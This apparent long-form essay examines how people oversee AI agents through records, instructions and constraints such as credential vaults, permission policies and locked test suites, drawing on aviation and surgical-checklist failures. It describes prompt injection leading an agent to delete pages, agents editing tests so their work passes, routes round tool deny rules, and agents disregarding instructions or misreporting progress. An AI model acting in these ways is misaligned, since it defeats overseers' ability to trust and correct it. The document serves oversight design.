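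Hiding a credential from an agent helps prevent theft, but the agent can still misuse it. If the token allows deleting pages and planted text persuades the model to delete some, the proxy will pass on the request. A token with a narrower scope would prevent this, but hi120ki found that the vault couldn't narrow a token's scope. For example, it couldn't make a Slack token read-only if the token allowed both reading and posting. The customer had to obtain a narrower token or block the tool that posts. hi120ki also found that anyone with access to a company's workspace could start a session with a colleague's credentials, and the agent would then act with that colleague's permissions. Customers therefore need to keep credentials out of the agent's reach, limit what each token allows and control who uses which vault.

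Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, may be an exception to the rule. The engineers use a project's token to copy the code into the sandbox and then "wire it into the local git remote", so the agent can upload its changes without handling the token. A Git remote is normally an entry in a settings file inside the project, and the engineers don't explain in their post what stops the agent's code from reading a token there.

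Anthropic later extended the design to command-line programs, many of which read a key from their environment. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the sandbox holds only a placeholder, and the real key replaces it when a request leaves for an approved address. Docker, which makes container software, also puts placeholders in its sandboxes.

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* lists some difficulties that the placeholder causes. A program that checks the format of its key may reject the placeholder, and a program that uses its key to compute a signature will produce an invalid signature. Some programs exchange their key for a temporary token, which arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and put the token in the vault.

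### What an overseer learns from each, and what it costs

An overseer can learn from a record what the agent did, but only as far as the record goes. Records are easy to collect, but a person or a program has to read them, and nobody can read two weeks of tool calls closely. hi120ki noted that tools for searching large numbers of sessions were still missing. Records also contain whatever data the agent handled. Because Managed Agents stores conversations and outputs on its servers, Anthropic will not sign the agreement that US health-privacy law requires for patient data.

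Instructions show an overseer what people wanted from the agent. Agents sometimes disregard instructions they have read, so the overseer also has to compare the instructions with a record of what happened. Instructions are the easiest of the three to write and by far the most flexible. For example, "Don't contact customers about problems we could fix ourselves" is a reasonable instruction, but no permission setting could express it, because somebody has to judge which problems qualify.

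An overseer can use a constraint to rule out some actions without reading a log. If the sandbox can't reach the customer database, the agent didn't delete it. A record of a blocked attempt is also useful, because it shows that the agent tried something forbidden. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, the log entry for each call to one of the service's own tools shows whether the permission check allowed it, denied it or asked a person.

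Overseers learn less from a constraint when it blocks nothing for weeks. The students obeyed rules that most of them couldn't state, and an agent may likewise stay within a limit that it would ignore if it could. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article about controls for programming agents, raises a similar doubt about automatic checks that never find anything, which may mean either that the work is good or that the checks are poor.

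Constraints also get in the way of legitimate work. When a tool needs approval, the session waits indefinitely for an answer, so a request made at midnight can delay work until morning. A bigger limitation is that people can forbid only what they foresaw and can express mechanically. The article on harness engineering illustrates this with the mistakes that programming agents commonly make. Automatic checks reliably find duplicated code, missing test coverage and style violations. A second model can sometimes recognise an over-engineered solution, but it is slower, more expensive and less consistent. Neither reliably catches a misdiagnosed problem, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction. An overseer can withhold access to the database, but permissions can't prevent an agent that is allowed to build features from building the wrong one.

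### A test suite with and without a lock

Running a test suite produces a record of which tests passed, but what the overseer can conclude from it depends on who can change the suite. If the agent can edit the tests, a request to leave them alone is only an instruction. When a test of a user-management feature passes, for example, the feature may work, or the agent may have changed the test, as agents have sometimes done. The overseer has to check the history of the test files to find out which.

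Write-protecting the test files turns the ban on editing them into a constraint, so the agent can't pass by changing the tests. The protection has to cover every way the agent could change the files. Anthropic's coding agent accepts deny rules, which stop it from using a named tool, but a rule that blocks only the editing tool may leave the agent free to overwrite the same file with a shell command. It is safer to keep the master copy of the test suite outside the sandbox and run the tests from there.

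The suite can also constrain the project if the harness rejects any change that fails a test. People then have to fix any wrong tests, because the agent no longer can. Locking the tests doesn't improve them. According to *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, most people who give their agents a lot of freedom rely on AI-written tests, which aren't good enough yet. The article adds that no check can establish that software is correct if nobody clearly specified what it should do.

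### A summary for the next session

Suppose the agent, with its context window nearly full, writes, "Login works. User management still fails. Next, undo yesterday's change to the permissions code." The first two sentences are a record and the last is an instruction. The terms "record", "instruction" and "constraint" describe what text does for its reader, so a single file can contain more than one kind.

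The summary is only the agent's account of its own work. It also leaves details out, and Anthropic's engineers point out that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. An overseer who has the full log can compare the summary with the events it describes. A constraint can help a little, such as having the harness keep a session open until the file has an entry for every feature. But the harness can't ensure that an entry is true unless it can test it.

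The instruction in the summary needs attention because no person wrote or approved it. An overseer who reads only the standing instructions will miss it, yet it may influence the next session more than anything else in the agent's files.

### A permission that depends on judgement

For each tool in Managed Agents, the customer can choose to allow every call, approve each one personally, or use a setting called "auto". With "auto", Anthropic's server evaluates every call and allows it, denies it, or passes it to the customer if it can't decide. The server takes into account the agent's earlier calls and the customer's requests, so it may allow one use of a tool and deny another.

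This constrains the agent because a denied command doesn't run, regardless of the agent's judgment. Even the customer can't override the denial. Unlike a missing key, though, the limit isn't mechanical, so the server can respond to situations that nobody listed in advance, but its decisions are less predictable. The server treats everything in the customer's messages as the customer's intention, so if a company passes on messages from the public, a stranger can get a call allowed that the server would otherwise have denied. Anthropic recommends requiring a person's approval for any tool that such a stranger shouldn't use freely. The policies also don't cover tools that run in the customer's own software.

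An overseer who relies on "auto" depends on the server's judgement instead of the agent's compliance. This may be better, because the server ignores instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or a tool's output, but its judgement needs testing too.

### Constitutions and model specifications

AI companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents reach the model differently from an agent's standing instructions, even though they also look like instructions.

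Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses it to generate training data and to rank the model's responses. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how Richard Weiss persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that wasn't in its system prompt, which suggests that the text itself got into the weights. Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the model's training, and later published the full constitution, which is more than 35,000 tokens long.

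The test with Otto's notebook separates an agent's progress file from Anthropic's constitution. Editing the progress file may change how the agent acts in its next session, but editing the constitution won't change how any agent acts until Anthropic trains the model again, unless a harness also supplies the new text. The constitution is outside the model but affects agents mostly through training, so for an agent already at work, it is closer to a record of what the company was aiming for than to an instruction.

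Azar reports that the constitution includes "hard constraints", such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. The name can mislead, because these rules hold only as far as training has made the model comply, while a sandbox or a filter outside the model that blocks such answers would not depend on the model's compliance.

OpenAI is explicit about the gap between text and model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says that it is written mainly for people. The company usually aims for a description that is up to three months ahead of its current models. It gives four reasons why those models don't fully match the Spec:

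- Training may lag behind changes to the text.
- Training may accidentally teach something that conflicts with it.
- No training can cover every situation.
- A model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently somewhere new.

The last reason matters most to an overseer, because neither the text nor the model's good answers in training would reveal it.

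OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI's models did not yet fully reflect the new version, and the company was exploring other ways to train them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, and that developers and users give their own directions within those boundaries. An agent's instructions therefore come partly from its weights and partly from its context window, and an overseer can edit only what is in the window.

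Anthropic prefers principles for a similar reason. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to use good judgement in new situations, models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Constraints can't cover these situations because nobody foresaw them.

The documents still help in judging an agent's conduct, because without a published standard, a user who sees an agent do something odd can't tell whether the company intended it. An unclear standard is less useful, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Finding out how closely a model follows the text requires testing it. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. A good score is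 evidence about behaviour in similar situations, but an agent in the second week of a project may be in a very different one.

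## How shared records have misled human teams

Hutchins never saw a crew fail to compute and set its approach speeds, but other crews have taken off with badly wrong speeds after checking their figures several times. One was the crew of Emirates flight 407, an Airbus A340 that left Melbourne for Dubai on the night of 20 March 2009 with 257 passengers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau had a voice recording of the pilots' preparations, and its report *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) reconstructs them almost second by second.

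### One wrong digit

Take-off speeds, like landing speeds, depend on the aeroplane's weight. The most important here is the rotation speed, at which the pilot raises the nose. This crew used a laptop instead of a booklet of cards. A pilot typed in the weight, wind, temperature and several other items, and the laptop calculated the speeds, a flap setting and how far the crew could reduce engine thrust to limit wear. The laptop had no data link to the aeroplane, so the pilots copied everything in and out by hand.

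The aeroplane's own computer gave a take-off weight of 361.9 tonnes. Crews at the airline commonly added a tonne to allow for late changes, so the first officer meant to type 362.9 into the laptop. He typed 262.9, most likely because the 2 key is next to the 3. It calculated a rotation speed of 145 knots, when the correct weight would have given 161, and a thrust setting that was much too low. He copied the weight and the results onto the paper flight plan. He thought one result, a temperature that determines the thrust, looked high and intended to check it, but other tasks distracted him, and he believed later checks would show whether it was wrong.

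The crew had six more chances to notice. Five of them went as follows:

1. The captain had to compare what the first officer had typed into the laptop with the weight in the aeroplane's computer. He read the runway details aloud and continued silently for about half a minute, during which somebody else in the cockpit made a remark and both pilots answered. ATSB could not establish whether he finished.
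2. The two pilots then had to compare the laptop's weight with the computer's weight aloud. They left this out, probably because of the distractions and because the first officer was busy confirming the departure clearance with air traffic control.
3. The captain typed the laptop's results into the aeroplane's computer and read them back from its screen, while the first officer followed on the flight plan. Everything matched, because both sets of figures came from the laptop. The weight wasn't part of this check.
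4. Each pilot had to compare the weight in the aeroplane's computer with the one on the flight plan, silently. The voice recording can't show whether either of them did. The instruction to check or revise "if required" could suggest that the step mattered only after a late change in weight.
5. The first officer had to read both of those weights aloud. He read 361.9 from the computer. Then he looked at 262.9 on the flight plan, said 326.9, and immediately changed it to 362.9. The captain therefore heard two weights that were a tonne apart, as they should have been.

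The remaining check compared two calculations of green dot speed, at which the aeroplane gets the most lift for its drag with flaps and wheels retracted. This speed depends only on weight and altitude, so comparing the calculations can reveal a wrong weight. The procedure required the two to agree within 2 knots, but the laptop had calculated 225 knots from the wrong weight and the aeroplane's computer had calculated 265 knots from the right one.

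The captain read out 225, and the first officer answered "checked", though he could not later recall comparing it with anything. About a minute later the first officer read out 265, and the captain hesitated and said "yes". The flight plan had no box for this speed, so the captain had written the laptop's figure on a separate piece of paper, and he may have relied on memory instead of looking at it. Both figures begin with 2 and end with 5, so someone who expects a discrepancy of two or three knots, and therefore looks at the last digit, could miss the difference.

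The aeroplane left the terminal seven minutes early, so nobody was in a hurry, and ATSB thought it unlikely that fatigue had impaired the pilots. No instrument showed them whether the aeroplane was accelerating fast enough, and to all four pilots aboard, the acceleration felt normal for a heavy A340. The aeroplane reached the calculated rotation speed with about a kilometre of runway left. The first officer pulled back, the tail hit the ground, and the captain called for full thrust. The aeroplane ran off the end of the runway before it climbed away, and it struck a light and several antennas. The crew dumped fuel and landed safely. They noticed the wrong weight while preparing for that landing, according to *A340 Tailstrike Melbourne Airport*, a presentation by Ballard, an ATSB investigator.

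### Copies and independent checks

In the third check, the pilots compared the aeroplane's computer with the flight plan. The speeds would have matched whatever weight the first officer had typed because, like those on the speed bugs and their card, they came from the same entry. The airline designed this check only to catch copying mistakes. An overseer faces the same limit if an AI agent writes "login works" in its progress file, repeats it in a summary for the next session and includes it in a report, because all three records repeat a single claim.

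The failure of the other five checks is harder to explain, because they used information that the typing slip had not affected. The aeroplane's computer had the correct weight throughout, and carefully comparing its figures with the laptop's would have exposed the error.

The checks were not independent of one another, although the information they used was independent of the slip. The same two people did them within about three minutes, with many interruptions. Both trusted the laptop, whose figures the captain had found to be "always right". The first officer had learned that weight errors usually affected the digits on the right, so he tended to look there. Both men had seen the procedures catch errors before, and both believed that a colleague would later find anything they missed. The one-tonne allowance also made it normal for the two weights to differ.

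The checks may have weakened one another. The ATSB suggests that the first officer's "checked" in reply to 225 knots led the captain to treat the green dot speed as already verified. If so, the captain relied on a comparison that had probably never happened.

Some invented figures show how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose that each of three checks misses one error in ten. If the misses are independent, the share of errors that gets past all three is

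0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as an interruption that spoils all three checks at once. This cause lets through 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of all errors, or 20 in 1,000. The remaining independent misses add less than 1 in 1,000. The total is about 20 in 1,000, twenty times the first result, although each check misses no more errors than before. A fourth check with the same weakness would hardly change the total, but halving the share of misses with a shared cause would nearly halve it.

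Assuming that a check misses only one error in ten may be optimistic. ATSB cites a 2004 study by Thomas and colleagues, who observed airline crews at work and found that they detected fewer than half of their own errors. Checklists and similar defences caught only 0.8% of the errors. A checklist covers only some of the mistakes a crew can make, so this figure is not the success rate of any particular check, but it gives little reason to assume that checks rarely fail.

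A check can also pass and still be useless because it tests the wrong thing. In Auckland in 2003, the first officer of a Boeing 747 wrote a weight of 247,400 kilograms on a card instead of 347,400 and looked up the speeds for the lower figure. The captain compared the weight in the aeroplane's computer with the weight on the loadsheet, the document that lists what is on board. Both were correct, so they matched, but the comparison did not include the card. The captain then typed in the speeds from the card, replacing those the computer had calculated from the correct weight. The speeds differed by about 20 knots, but the computer accepted the change without a warning, and the tail struck the runway.

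The Emirates procedures had a similar gap. One guide allowed the captain to take the green dot speed from either the laptop or a printed handbook. A captain who looked up the correct weight in the handbook would get 265 knots, which would match the aeroplane's computer and leave the laptop's error uncorrected.

### What would have been independent

A second captain aboard Emirates 407, there to relieve the first on the 14-hour flight, might have caught the mistake. The relief captain had a personal habit of checking the take-off figures, sometimes by redoing the whole calculation on the spare laptop. That night the first officer was using the main laptop, and people standing in the cockpit blocked the way to the spare.

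After the accident, the airline turned this habit into a procedure that required each pilot to calculate the take-off figures on a separate laptop. The Melbourne accident could then be repeated only if both pilots made the same typing slip or failed to compare their answers properly. But the two calculations would still share some sources of error. If both pilots read the weight from the aeroplane's computer and that weight is wrong, they will agree on the wrong speeds. The two laptops on Emirates 407 also had the same software version and database, so a fault in the software or the database would have affected both laptops. An AI agent that reviews another's work has a similar limitation if both run on the same model.

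Airbus instead developed software that compares the speeds a crew enters with limits that the aeroplane calculates from its own weight. In a simulation with the figures from Melbourne, the software displayed a warning. This check is less likely to fail together with the others because it doesn't depend on the pilots' attention or expectations, though it does depend on the weight in the aeroplane's computer. *Steps Towards a Robust Analysis of Procedure* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2009) considers how established techniques from computing for fault tolerance, which keep a system working when one of its parts fails, might apply to a crew's preparations.

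The pilots might also have caught the error from their own sense of what the numbers should be. Hutchins's pilots learned roughly what speeds to expect for a given weight. The Emirates crew flew several versions of the A330 and A340, and in the two months before the accident their take-off weights had ranged from about 150 to 370 tonnes. All four pilots had seen figures much like the wrong ones on the same type of aeroplane. The captain and first officer told the investigators that such figures had become "just numbers".

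### A record corrected to fit a belief

When the first officer read the weights aloud, he corrected himself and also changed the 262.9 on the flight plan to 362.9 by adding a tail to the 2. He thought he had miscopied the figure from the laptop. This was a reasonable guess, since people often miscopy figures and he knew that 362.9 was right. He could have tested it by looking at the laptop, but he had put it away a few seconds before this round of checks began.

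Before the correction, the flight plan had contained the clearest evidence of the mistake, a weight 99 tonnes below the one in the aeroplane's computer. Afterwards the two weights were consistent, but the speeds written on the same page were still based on the lower one. When people correct a record to fit what they believe, they can erase the evidence that they are wrong. Anyone who consulted the flight plan later, including the captain, would have found support for the idea that the crew had used the right weight.

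As Hutchins points out, people detect errors by comparing two representations, but comparison was not enough here. The first officer noticed that two figures differed, then had to decide which was wrong and why. He correctly identified the wrong figure but misunderstood how the error had arisen. To find the cause, he needed to trace the figure to its source.

The investigators could see what had happened because the altered 3 didn't look like the other 3s in the first officer's handwriting. He remembered making the change, but he worked out when he had made it only when he listened to the voice recording in the ATSB's laboratory and heard himself stumble over the number. The recording existed partly by luck. The captain had noticed that the first officer hadn't set up the overhead panel, and he switched the recorder on while setting up the panel himself, less than three minutes before the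 first officer typed the weight.

Two practices would have preserved the evidence. A crew can cross out a wrong figure and write the new one beside it, so that both remain legible, and it can trace any discrepancy to its source before correcting either figure. An append-only session log automatically keeps both the old entry and the new one. When an AI agent overwrites an entry in an ordinary notes file, the change leaves no visible sign such as an odd-looking 3, and a reader can recover the old entry only if other software has kept earlier versions.

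### What Hutchins's account leaves out

Ballard lists twelve other accidents like this one between 1991 and 2008, and says these are only some of the reported cases. One was the crash of a Boeing 747 freighter at Halifax, Canada, that killed all seven people on board. The accidents involved different airlines, aircraft and procedures. Two groups of researchers have asked whether Hutchins's description of a cockpit can account for such failures, and both think it leaves something out.

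To study how crews calculate take-off speeds, Éder Henriqson and colleagues read documents, observed flights, interviewed people and analysed 22 events in which the process had failed. Like Hutchins, they treated the whole cockpit as the unit of analysis. The same research forms part of Henriqson's doctoral thesis, *Analysis of joint cognitive systems* (2010), in which he sorts the ways the calculation can fail into 12 typical patterns. He also identifies four vulnerabilities, which he regards more as characteristics of the process than as faults in particular people or machines. The Melbourne accident can illustrate each of them.

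- The representations in a cockpit are always partial and incomplete. On Hutchins's cards, each set of speeds was printed with its weight. In the Emirates cockpit, once the captain had typed the speeds into the aeroplane's computer, they were there without the weight that had produced them.
- Some steps require interpretation. A pilot who moves a marker to 152 needs only to copy the number, but the first officer who found 262.9 on the flight plan had to decide what it meant.
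- People and machines don't coordinate in the standard order. The procedures assumed that the pilots would finish one step before starting the next. In fact, the captain was checking the laptop while the first officer prepared to speak to air traffic control.
- The controls against failure are accurate but inadequate. A limit of 2 knots is a very precise test, and the crew still accepted a difference of 40.

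Henriqson's research is more useful than Hutchins's for deciding how far to trust a record, because it starts with failures and looks for what they have in common. Hutchins describes how a procedure works when people follow it and mentions the errors that can arise. Henriqson's research doesn't show how often the process fails, though, because the 22 events came to the researchers' attention only after something had gone wrong. The four vulnerabilities also don't predict which flight will fail next, since all of them are present on flights that go well.

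Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argue that neither account goes far enough. They recorded pilots thinking aloud, sat in on debriefings after simulator tests, and showed pilots recordings of their own simulator flights to help them recall what they had done. They conclude that much of flying consists of "kinetic melodies", bodily routines in which each movement leads into the next. These routines are easiest to see when a pilot flies more than one type of aeroplane, because a routine learned in one cockpit can start up in another where it doesn't fit.

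An accident in Copenhagen in 1999 looks like an example, although it comes from the ATSB's review of similar cases, not from this study. The first officer of a Boeing 767 entered the aeroplane's weight without fuel in the space for its take-off weight. He had little experience of the 767 and had previously flown the MD-80, on which the weight without fuel was the correct entry. A third pilot noticed an error in the figure for the aeroplane's balance, and the crew corrected it. This may have interrupted their normal checks, and they didn't notice that the weight was also wrong.

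The first officer's habit came from the MD-80, and no card, screen or flight plan in the Copenhagen cockpit recorded it. An observer who inspected every artifact there, starting with the cards and dials as Hutchins does, would have found a wrong number without learning why the first officer had entered it, or that he was likely to do so again. The observer would also have needed to know what the first officer used to fly. The evidence from Melbourne supports a weaker version of this point. ATSB found that flying several aircraft types had left the crew without a firm sense of what was normal, but it didn't find that they had carried over a routine from another aeroplane.

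### A completed checklist in surgery

When a check leaves a written record, people can end up filling in the record without doing the check. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau cites an older study of cockpit checklists in which pilots often gave the right answer as soon as they heard an item, without looking at the relevant switch or display. In surgery, researchers have compared completed checklists with what happened to patients.

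The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The items include the patient's identity, whether antibiotics have been given and whether the count of sponges and instruments is complete. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no separate control group, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes at the hospitals or from the attention of being studied.

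Ontario then adopted surgical checklists across the province and required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. Hospitals reported using the checklists in nearly every operation. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after. The adjusted death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and the complication rate was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

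Lucian Leape, a surgeon known for his work on patient safety, replied in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that the likely reason was that Ontario's teams had not really used the checklist. Ticking the boxes helps a patient only if the team carries out the actions, and he thought changing how a team works takes far longer than a few months. The study also could not rule out a worthwhile reduction in deaths, because its result was compatible with anything from a drop of about a fifth to a slight increase.

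Leape's explanation is plausible, but the Ontario data can't confirm it, because they contain the hospitals' reports and not observations of the teams. *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Levy, Senter and colleagues, 2012) reports direct observations of 142 operations at a children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that every team had completed the part of the checklist meant to be done before the first cut, but no team had carried out all 13 of its items, and the average was four. Nearly all the teams confirmed the patient's name and the procedure, but they often skipped the rest.

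There is also better evidence that the checklist can help when teams use it. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced it at two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical specialty at a time and in random order, using the specialties still waiting as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Ontario's null result is therefore a good reason to doubt that the compliance figures measured what teams did, rather than to abandon the checklist.

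The people who watched those 142 operations learned something they could not have learned from the completed forms. For an AI agent, the session log can sometimes replace the observers. If the agent ticks "ran the full test suite" on its task list, an overseer can look for the command and its output in the log. But an item such as "considered the effect on existing customers" leaves no such trace, so the overseer has only the tick to go on.

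## The argument for overseeing the artifacts, premise by premise

A reliable session log is only part of the case for overseeing an agent through its artifacts. The whole argument has four premises:

1. On a long task, information the agent needs has to pass through artifacts.
2. Overseers can read those artifacts.
3. What the overseers read governs what the agent does.
4. They can act on it in time.

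If all of these premises are true, people can use the artifacts to find out what the agent is doing and why, and to correct or stop it, without examining the model's internals. If any one of them is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. The agent that maintains the web application might keep a clear notes file and ignore it, or its log might accurately record a deletion that nobody sees until an hour later. Testing whether the text governs the agent requires experiments on particular models. The other premises depend more on how people build agents and organise their own work.

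### Premise 1: information has to pass through artifacts

This premise is about information specific to the task. An agent can write a database query without consulting a file because it learned how during training, but it can't have learned during training that user management broke on Tuesday.

Zhou and colleagues describe how developers came to keep such facts outside the model. Developers first tried to improve agents by training better models, then by writing better prompts, and more recently by building memory stores, skill files and other software around the model. One reason for the shift is that the facts of a job keep changing. Correcting a fact in the weights means retraining or editing the model, which can damage its other abilities, whereas a change to a file takes effect at once. In some designs, the agent has little choice but to use the files. In a system called InfiAgent,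 they are the only authoritative record of the task, and at each step the model reads a snapshot of them and a few recent actions instead of the full history.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, express the idea mathematically for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees something about the past. In their example, a reader called Alice marks her place by folding the corner of a page. Whenever she sees the folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before. In general, an observation o is an artifact of a different observation o′ if, at any time t,

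P(the agent observed o′ before t | it observes o at t) = 1.

They prove that an agent can then remember less. If a history H contains m observations, at least one of them an artifact, there is a shorter history H′ with m − 1 observations for which

I(next observation; H′) = I(next observation; H),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Alice can forget the unfolded page, since the folded one already implies it.

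Few of a working agent's files would meet this definition. The entry "login works" doesn't guarantee that anybody saw the login work, because the agent may have written it by mistake. An entry in an append-only session log comes closer to meeting it. Martin and colleagues accept that external memory need not offer certainty and leave the case of partial information to later work.

### Does a goal need a fixed amount of memory?

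A talk by the paper's first author, Martin (2026), *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, argues for external memory from two assumptions. Capacity here means the amount of storage, such as the number of weights.

- Achieving a goal requires a fixed amount of capacity.
- Capacity comes only from the agent or from its environment.
- Therefore, if an agent achieves the same goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have supplied the rest.

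The experiments measured this with simulated agents that had to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid whose squares showed only sparse random dots. The simpler of two kinds of agent could use between 16 and 576 weights for each possible action. Agents with 16 weights that could see the shortest path on the grid earned more reward than agents with 64 weights that could not. By Martin's reasoning, the path supplied up to 64 − 16 = 48 weights per action.

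There are two reasons to treat that figure with caution. Without a path, no agent of this kind reached the goal with fewer than 256 weights, so the 64-weight agents were a weak baseline. Each weight also corresponded to one pixel of the agent's view, so agents with less memory saw less of the grid.

The assumption that the requirement is fixed is also doubtful. Zhou and colleagues adopt Norman's account, in which an artifact changes the task. A shopping list, for example, replaces recalling items with recognising them. The visible path seems to have changed the task too, by removing the need for a map rather than storing one. Martin and colleagues note that an agent that can see the path needs to respond to only a few pixels. It can follow the line without the map that an agent unable to see the path would have to learn.

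Geometric landmarks also helped. Agents with 256 weights and landmarks did at least as well as agents with 400 weights and no landmarks. The landmarks probably just made places easier to tell apart. They contain no record of where the agent has been, yet the same calculation would count them as up to 144 weights of memory.

Information that an agent doesn't hold internally may not be recorded externally either, so an overseer may have nothing to read. For example, an agent with a good test suite doesn't need to remember which features work, because it can rerun the tests. Until it does, there may be no file that lists user management as failing.

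Premise 1 holds without the assumption. As long as the weights stay fixed and every session starts blank, anything an agent learns in one session and uses in a later one must be stored outside the model.

Information need not pass through a note, however. In another experiment, the agent left a slowly fading trail as it moved. Martin and colleagues gave no reward for leaving or following the trail, but agents of nearly every size did better with it, and at one size the gain passed their statistical test for external memory. These agents were small programs in a grid, very different from language models, but a coding agent also leaves traces that nobody intended as messages, such as half-written functions and file names. The next session can pick up information from these traces that an overseer who reads only the progress file will miss.

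### What better models still need

Agents need some artifacts only because the current model has a weakness. For example, context resets kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stopping too early, but Anthropic's engineers write that with Opus 4.5 the resets "had become dead weight". They conclude that harnesses in general contain assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date. Zhou and colleagues expect the same elsewhere. For instance, a model that can use a longer context window may need only a simpler memory system.

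The engineers kept the session log, though. They expect future models to still need stored state and a place to run code, although they don't try to predict how harnesses will manage the context window. The log is likely to outlast the agent's handoff notes, because computers will still crash even with a better model, and a new harness needs the log to take over after a crash. Without the notes, an overseer still loses the agent's description of what it means to do next, since the log mostly contains what it has done.

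Longer context windows do little to weaken the premise. Windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens to well over 100,000, but Zhou and colleagues point out that models use long inputs unevenly, so engineers still have to select what goes in. The harness sends whatever they select as text, and can save it. If a window could hold two weeks of work, the overseer would have a complete transcript, but it would be more to read, with fewer summaries to help.

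Learning after deployment would be a more serious problem, because the lessons would go into weights that nobody can read. The adapter that Suri and Manocha tested on small models works this way, and Google Research is developing a method for large ones. Zhou and colleagues write that repeated training can make a model lose earlier abilities and is often too slow for facts that change daily. These are engineering problems, so they may be solved. A company could then make premise 1 false for its agents by changing how it updates the model.

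Plans may move in the opposite direction. Most agents form them in the context window and lose them when it is cleared. Zhou and colleagues think plans could become lasting files that people and agents can inspect, revise and share, which would give an overseer more to read about the agent's intentions.

### Premise 2: overseers can read the artifacts

Reading agents' logs takes time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. A person reading at 240 words a minute would need half an hour to check it. If each of the nearly 2,000 sessions in Anthropic's compiler project had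 produced a log that long, reading them all would take about 1,000 hours.

An agent's records may not explain its behavior to someone who reads them. According to Passi and Singh, the relevant information is scattered across plans, tool calls, memory and other records, and users often can't tell from it why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy.

Reading can still reveal errors that a check of the output would miss. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory whose researchers were testing agents on lab tasks, one of which was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies. The agent passed because its figures fell within the permitted range. When the team reviewed how it had worked, they found that it had used a single fly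 to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to the average.

The team didn't need to look inside the model to discover this. They did need to know how a biologist would do the analysis, much as Hutchins needed to know what the speed bugs meant. They also had to recheck an answer that looked correct, and an overseer with a thousand such answers can recheck only a few.

Some artifacts are in formats that people can't read. Zhou and colleagues mention a memory system called ENGRAM, which compresses memories into "latent state representations" (arrays of numbers), and another called MemVerse, which turns some of an agent's experience into small neural components. An operator can copy or delete these, but they are about as hard to interpret as activations. If the agent translated them, the overseer would have to check the translation too. Operators can avoid the problem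 by requiring artifacts to be text, though the agent may perform somewhat worse.

An overseer also needs permission to see the records. The company that runs an agent service, the business that rents it and an outside investigator have very different access. Anthropic's engineers, for example, couldn't freely enter containers that held customers' data, while customers can delete the session logs that an investigator might want. Unless access is agreed in advance, it depends on the vendor's goodwill after an accident. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, organisations require access to the logs relevant to an incident, a right to independent assessment and clear rules on how long the vendor keeps data.

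### Premise 4: overseers can act in time

Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into four components:

- **Knowledge:** users understand what the system can do, how it works and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** they can see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its output.
- **Control:** they can direct it, for example by limiting its tools or requiring confirmation.
- **Intervention:** they can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down its work before errors build up.

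A pause button helps only if a person can tell when to press it, so intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. In the systems Passi and Singh examined, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, and sometimes ways to control the agent, but neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh say this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear explanation of the agent's actions.

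An overseer who needs half an hour to understand a log can't prevent an action that takes the agent a second. Zhou and colleagues describe several ways to give the overseer time. A harness can wait for approval before each consequential action, hold finished work for review before anything depends on it, or let the agent run until a warning sign appears, such as an irreversible operation.

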